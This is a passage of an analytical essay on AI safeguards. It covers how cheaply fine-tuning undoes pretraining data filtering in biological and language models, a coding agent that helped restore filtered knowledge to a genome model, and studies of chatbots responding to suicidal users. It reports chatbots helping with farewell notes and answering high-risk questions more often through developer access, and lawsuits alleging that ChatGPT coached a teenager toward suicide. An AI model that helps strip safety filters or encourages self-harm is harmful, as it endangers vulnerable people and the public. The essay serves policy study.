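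The experiment suggests that keeping a tool's code secret is a poor safeguard once its training data are available. An outsider without the data would have a harder and more expensive job, which these tests didn't measure.

### Taking the hazard out of the training data

Developers of open-weight models can't check who uses them, so some instead leave dangerous material out of the training data to keep the model from learning it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this filtering to justify releasing a model openly.

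Filtering training data does weaken models where it is meant to. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting what a mutation does to a protein. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from added size as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on all other proteins, so legitimate users outside virology lost almost nothing.

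The protection was uneven, however. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the only virus family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model had become worse at predicting mutations.

Filtering was also cheap to undo. After further training on the missing proteins, the filtered models predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing, less than half a percent of what the original training required. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may last longer in bigger models, but the increase hardly mattered for models this small.

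*Deep Ignorance* (2025) had reported more hopeful results for language models. Models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous material, whereas earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing this filter would still cost less than $100. Filtering is a big technical advance because it multiplies the attacker's work by several hundred, but the attack was so cheap to begin with that it remains affordable. The calculation assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which many people don't. For biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) also found that further training could quickly restore filtered knowledge in some cases.

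AI agents may now supply some of the missing skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a GovAI case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an attempt to restore what filtering had removed from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, did the work in one weekend for about $760, using a coding agent that never refused.

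The attempt only partly succeeded. The altered model became much better at predicting the viral sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on a small set of new ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think the risk of misuse is low even with the altered model, because other public models already do better. The AI engineer who altered it was also far from a typical novice. The case study is good evidence that such attempts have become cheap, but much weaker evidence that a novice could restore a dangerous ability.

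Filtering dangerous data out of one model's training set leaves the data available to anyone who wants to add them back, much as a pesticide ban fails if farmers can still buy the product across the border. Controlling access to the data might last longer. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today. The public archive of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. An attacker can therefore rent the computing power but probably can't recreate a large experimental dataset. Access controls work only for new data, since nobody can recall what is already public, and they would again require checks on which scientists may see the data.

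### Buying time or building resilience

The best argument for restricting a model is that defenders can use the delay. This argument is strongest in computer security, because a flaw fixed this month stays fixed when attackers get an equally capable model. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

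But finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. The number of flaws found, like the number of dangerous requests a model refuses, measures activity rather than safety. A better measure would be how many flaws in widely used software the partners repaired, and how many users installed the repairs, before an unrestricted model could find those flaws.

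Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments cannot reliably stop the spread of AI capabilities, and that trying to do so concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure. They would put most of the defences at the points where an attacker has to use the model's output. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can examine the sender and the links. On this view, access checks mainly burden honest users, while determined attackers find another tool.

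The evidence on substitutes supports much of this. A lag of four to seven months is short, and the tests of filtering suggest that a downloaded model's safeguards can be easy to remove. But downstream defences also take time. A small hospital can't replace its old software in a week, and email filtering is a poor guide to dealing with a new biological virus that is already spreading. The equivalent defence in biology would be to stop attackers before they make anything physical. Righetti and colleagues recommend compulsory screening of DNA orders for this reason, but they also want access checks on powerful biological tools.

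The two positions overlap. Project Glasswing was an attempt to build resilience, and Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the general public for only about two months before it released Fable 5 with filters. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when a restriction stops being useful. A restriction is easiest to defend when a model can do something dangerous that no freely available model can, and when the people with early access can make repairs that protect everyone else. The case is weakest for requests like the question about patient samples, which an open-weight model will answer well for five cents.

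## Chatbots and people at risk of suicide

Some people who are thinking about suicide ask chatbots about the same medicines and pesticides that regulators have made harder to get, so this is the AI case most similar to consumer poisoning. As with paracetamol limits, the person being protected may try to get past the safeguard, and a short delay might save their life. But someone who asks a chatbot about suicide has also given a sign of risk that a cashier selling tablets rarely gets, and a flat refusal can waste that chance to help. Leading chatbots now encourage suicide much less often than earlier versions did, but no published study seems to show whether this has reduced self-harm.

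### What chatbots do when suicide comes up

A chatbot usually declines to give information about suicide methods and offers a crisis line. In the United States, this is normally the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text at any hour. The chatbot then continues the conversation or ends it. Some companies also check users' ages or offer parental controls.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared the leading companies' policies as of February 2026. Google's was among the strictest. If its filter flagged a message as probably about self-harm, Gemini showed crisis resources and did not continue the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT also gave crisis lines, but it continued the conversation and suggested "grounding" exercises, which turn a person's attention to their surroundings. Anthropic used a classifier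 that displayed a crisis banner. Meta published an optional filter for developers building on its Llama models. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper.

California now requires some of this by law. SB 243, signed in October 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

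### Apps and developer access

In 2025, McBain and colleagues found that chatbots responded fairly predictably to the safest and the most dangerous questions about suicide, but inconsistently to questions of intermediate risk. These questions are the hardest to judge because the same words could come from a worried parent, a student or someone in danger.

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the answer depends on how a person accesses the model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, asking each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the interface developers use to build their own products. They then counted direct answers, which gave specific information instead of refusing,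 redirecting the user to a crisis line or offering only general safety language.

| Clinicians' risk rating of the question | Direct answers in consumer apps | Direct answers through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |

Many of the questions were low-risk and deserved an answer, so the overall figures are not failure rates. The gap for the riskiest questions is more worrying, because it suggests that much of the protection comes from the app and not from the model. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model may not get that protection. Similarly, grandparents' pills lose the protection of their original bottle when somebody moves them to a pill organiser.

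### What has improved

In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce published an evaluation of dozens of models, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study*, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions.

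Most of the models still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some responses urged the user to seek support but supplied the harmful material anyway. Such responses would wrongly pass any test that gives credit for mentioning a crisis line.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The company Mpathic tested six major models and found that they gave few dangerous answers to direct prompts about suicide but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

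### When the user declines help

Many people who get a crisis line's number don't call it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

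All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. After the user declined, they differed widely in persistence, measured as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. Average persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Opus 5.5's average means that it dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least 148 of its 150 conversations.

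Persistence in recommending help is a poor measure of the quality of a chatbot's replies, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from doing so. Training for members of the public who may meet someone in crisis treats that question as central to persuading the person to accept help.

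The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This is a concern if it leads people to rely on a program instead of friends or doctors, but the study had no human participants, so it couldn't test this.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one persisted less, and in OpenAI's two pairs persistence fell by about half. Nepal and colleagues don't know why. The drop may not mean that the newer versions are less safe, because nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. The scoring also stopped at the first reply without a recommendation, so a chatbot that paused to listen and would have returned to the subject two replies later scored no better than one that had dropped it. The researchers also used developer access, through which Cantor and colleagues had found chatbots to be less cautious than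 in the apps most people use.

### A waiting period for information

The case for means restriction also supports delaying a chatbot's answers, even when it cannot identify who is in danger. Suicidal crises are often brief, so someone who cannot act at once may survive. Half of the patients interviewed in Oxford after paracetamol overdoses had acted within an hour of first thinking about it. Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University, applies this argument to information in The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent*. She acknowledges that some people have legitimate reasons to ask about suicide methods, and suggests a waiting period like the one some American states impose on gun buyers. A researcher or novelist would lose a little time, while a person in crisis might be safe when the wait ended.

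A gun shop keeps the gun during the waiting period, but a chatbot company withholds only information, which weakens the analogy. The person may already have what they need to act on an impulse. Most of the Oxford patients took tablets that were already at home. A chatbot's refusal would not have removed those tablets, whereas smaller packs might have meant there were fewer of them. Withholding information can help only if the answer would have made an attempt more likely or more dangerous.

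The same information may also be available through search engines, which have shown crisis lines for more than a decade but still return other results. To enforce a wait, a company would also have to recognise returning users, who could open a second account or try another company's chatbot.

A hypothetical example shows how these limits combine. Suppose 100 people in crisis ask a chatbot about methods, and a one-day wait would outlast the crisis for 80 of them. If the answer would have affected what happened to 20 of those 80, and 15 of the 20 find it elsewhere, the wait protects five people. That would still be a very good result for a measure so easy to adopt. But no one knows the real numbers. The answer could easily affect so few people, and so many of them could find it elsewhere, that the wait would protect almost nobody.

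Chatbots can encourage a person in a way that search engines don't, which favours Canca's proposal. Joel Stoddard, a psychiatrist who studies suicide prevention, points out that a chatbot gives people cues that it understands their situation. Canca says the conversation can keep escalating, with the chatbot offering more at each step. If the chatbot refuses to take part, it removes that encouragement, even if the facts remain available elsewhere. This benefit doesn't depend on a waiting period, and may be larger than the benefit of withholding the facts.

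### Pausing the whole conversation

A California bill, the PAUSE Act, would make the chatbot stop responding altogether. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) gives the bill's text before and after its April amendment. The original version required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a statement of intent to harm themselves or others. Under the amended version, the user gets a warning and crisis line details after the first such statement. A second statement within 72 hours stops the chatbot until a human moderator has reviewed the conversation and decided what to do.

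The bill's supporters include the California Academy of Family Physicians and its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which argues that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm within minutes. But the amended bill guarantees only that a moderator will look at the conversation, and it sets no deadline. A user who writes at three in the morning might wait hours with a crisis line's number but nobody to talk to. Users must also be warned that repeating what prompted the warning will end the conversation, so some will presumably stop saying it.

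False alarms would be common. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a filter that identified high-risk users perfectly would pause conversations with many people who were not going to die by suicide. This is a serious problem only if the pause itself does harm. The California Assembly Committee on Health notes a related worry in *AB 1988* (2026), that the bill's definition of a crisis statement might be broad enough to include low-risk remarks.

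The Assembly passed the bill, but by early July 2026 it had stalled in a Senate committee after its author cancelled a third hearing. If a version becomes law, operators will have to report every pause and how long it lasted. These reports would show how often users had to wait, but not what happened to them.

### The risk of abandoning someone

A refusal that ends the conversation succeeds when it stops someone from building a bioweapon, but it may feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself cause harm, and that showing a crisis number and ending the conversation may not be adequate support by clinical standards. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or involuntary hospital treatment, so the number alone may not help them.

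In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of withdrawal in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees, who played fictional clients and revealed a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, in each of seven messages. The therapists then checked each reply against clinical guidelines for responding to someone at risk.

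Nearly all of the model's replies expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 14% invited them to keep talking. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. After a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message.

Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk. However, each of the seven messages added one risk factor, so disclosed risk and conversation length always increased together. The model might have stopped inviting people to continue in any long conversation, whatever the topic. A comparison group of clients with ordinary problems would have separated the two explanations. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on, which is hard to describe as withdrawal.

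The result may not apply to current commercial chatbots either. In the October 2026 study, after the user declined help, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies. They seem more likely to keep a user talking without directing them to human help than to abandon the user.

Clinical research gives some reason for a chatbot to keep talking with a person at risk. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking patients about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. In that research, trained people asked the questions, and they can notice a change of tone and arrange care. The evidence supports letting a chatbot ask whether someone is safe, but it doesn't show that a long conversation with a chatbot is safe.

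### Teenagers and long conversations

Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% had consulted AI for mental health advice. The figure was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, so age checks for minors would miss the age group most likely to seek this advice.

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18, xAI sets the minimum for Grok at 13, and OpenAI has separate protections for teenagers. But a child can often get past these rules by giving a false age. When Denmark banned paracetamol sales to under-18s, a cashier could at least judge a customer's age by looking. A chatbot company that wants better evidence of age has to ask for identification, which some adults will be reluctant to link to a conversation about suicide.

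Parental controls that send alerts might bring help to a teenager with supportive parents, but a teenager who is afraid of their parents may stop confiding in anyone. Saltz and Leibowicz list as unresolved both how to balance teenagers' privacy with parents' rights and whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same protections.

California's law requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break, but only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so an operator that avoids finding out users' ages has fewer duties. Newsday (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He feared the bill might amount to a total ban for young people.

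Long conversations are particularly dangerous because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, safeguards can weaken as the exchange continues. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes a report by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which found that chatbots often gave appropriate scripted replies in short exchanges. In longer conversations resembling teenagers' real use, "performance degraded dramatically". Packaging tests have no equivalent of this failure, because conversation has no effect on a bottle cap. Chatbot testers need to run long conversations as well as single questions.

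### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

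OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that Raine had shown significant risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is accurate, the number of referrals a chatbot makes is a poor measure of its safety.

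Other families have made different allegations. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several of the plaintiffs, describes a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The suit alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that a good life was impossible. If this is true, a safeguard that only withheld information about methods would not have addressed the main danger.

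Kristie Carrier, a mother in New Brunswick, alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter Alice's suicide. CKOM reports that Carrier wants the court to order "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm, as well as independent safety audits. A hard stop would prevent a chatbot from reinforcing someone's despair for months, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it could abandon a person in crisis. A possible compromise is for the chatbot to stop discussing methods immediately but keep offering to talk about getting help.

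The number of cases is growing quickly. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its products assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

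Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that the threat of such suits will push companies towards blunt responses, such as cutting people off or giving out the 988 number whether or not anyone has mentioned suicide. The October 2026 study gives this argument mixed support. Every chatbot recommended outside help almost immediately, but after more than a year of litigation, the newer versions were less insistent than the older ones.

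The lawsuits may uncover chat logs and internal documents that researchers could not otherwise see. But the cases can't show how often chatbots cause or prevent suicide, because people who were helped by a conversation have no reason to sue.

### Evidence on self-harm itself

None of the evaluations described here links a chatbot safeguard to a change in self-harm. They measured what chatbots wrote, mostly in response to simulated users. Nepal and colleagues say the effect on help-seeking, an earlier step, is also untested. Research they cite suggests that it could be small, since only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine displays the number, and programmes to promote help-seeking have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour.

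California's new reporting rules will only partly fill the gap. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports may not contain anything that identifies users, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from checking whether a person who got a referral later went to hospital.

A company could run a better test by randomly assigning users in distress to one of two reasonable responses. One might repeat the crisis line's number, while the other asks what is stopping the person from calling. Crisis lines could count how many people from each group got in touch. With users' consent, researchers could also compare the groups' later hospital visits for self-harm. Comparing deaths would take an enormous trial because they are so rare, but the largest chatbots have far more users than the 224,000 people in Sri Lanka's trial of locked pesticide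 boxes.
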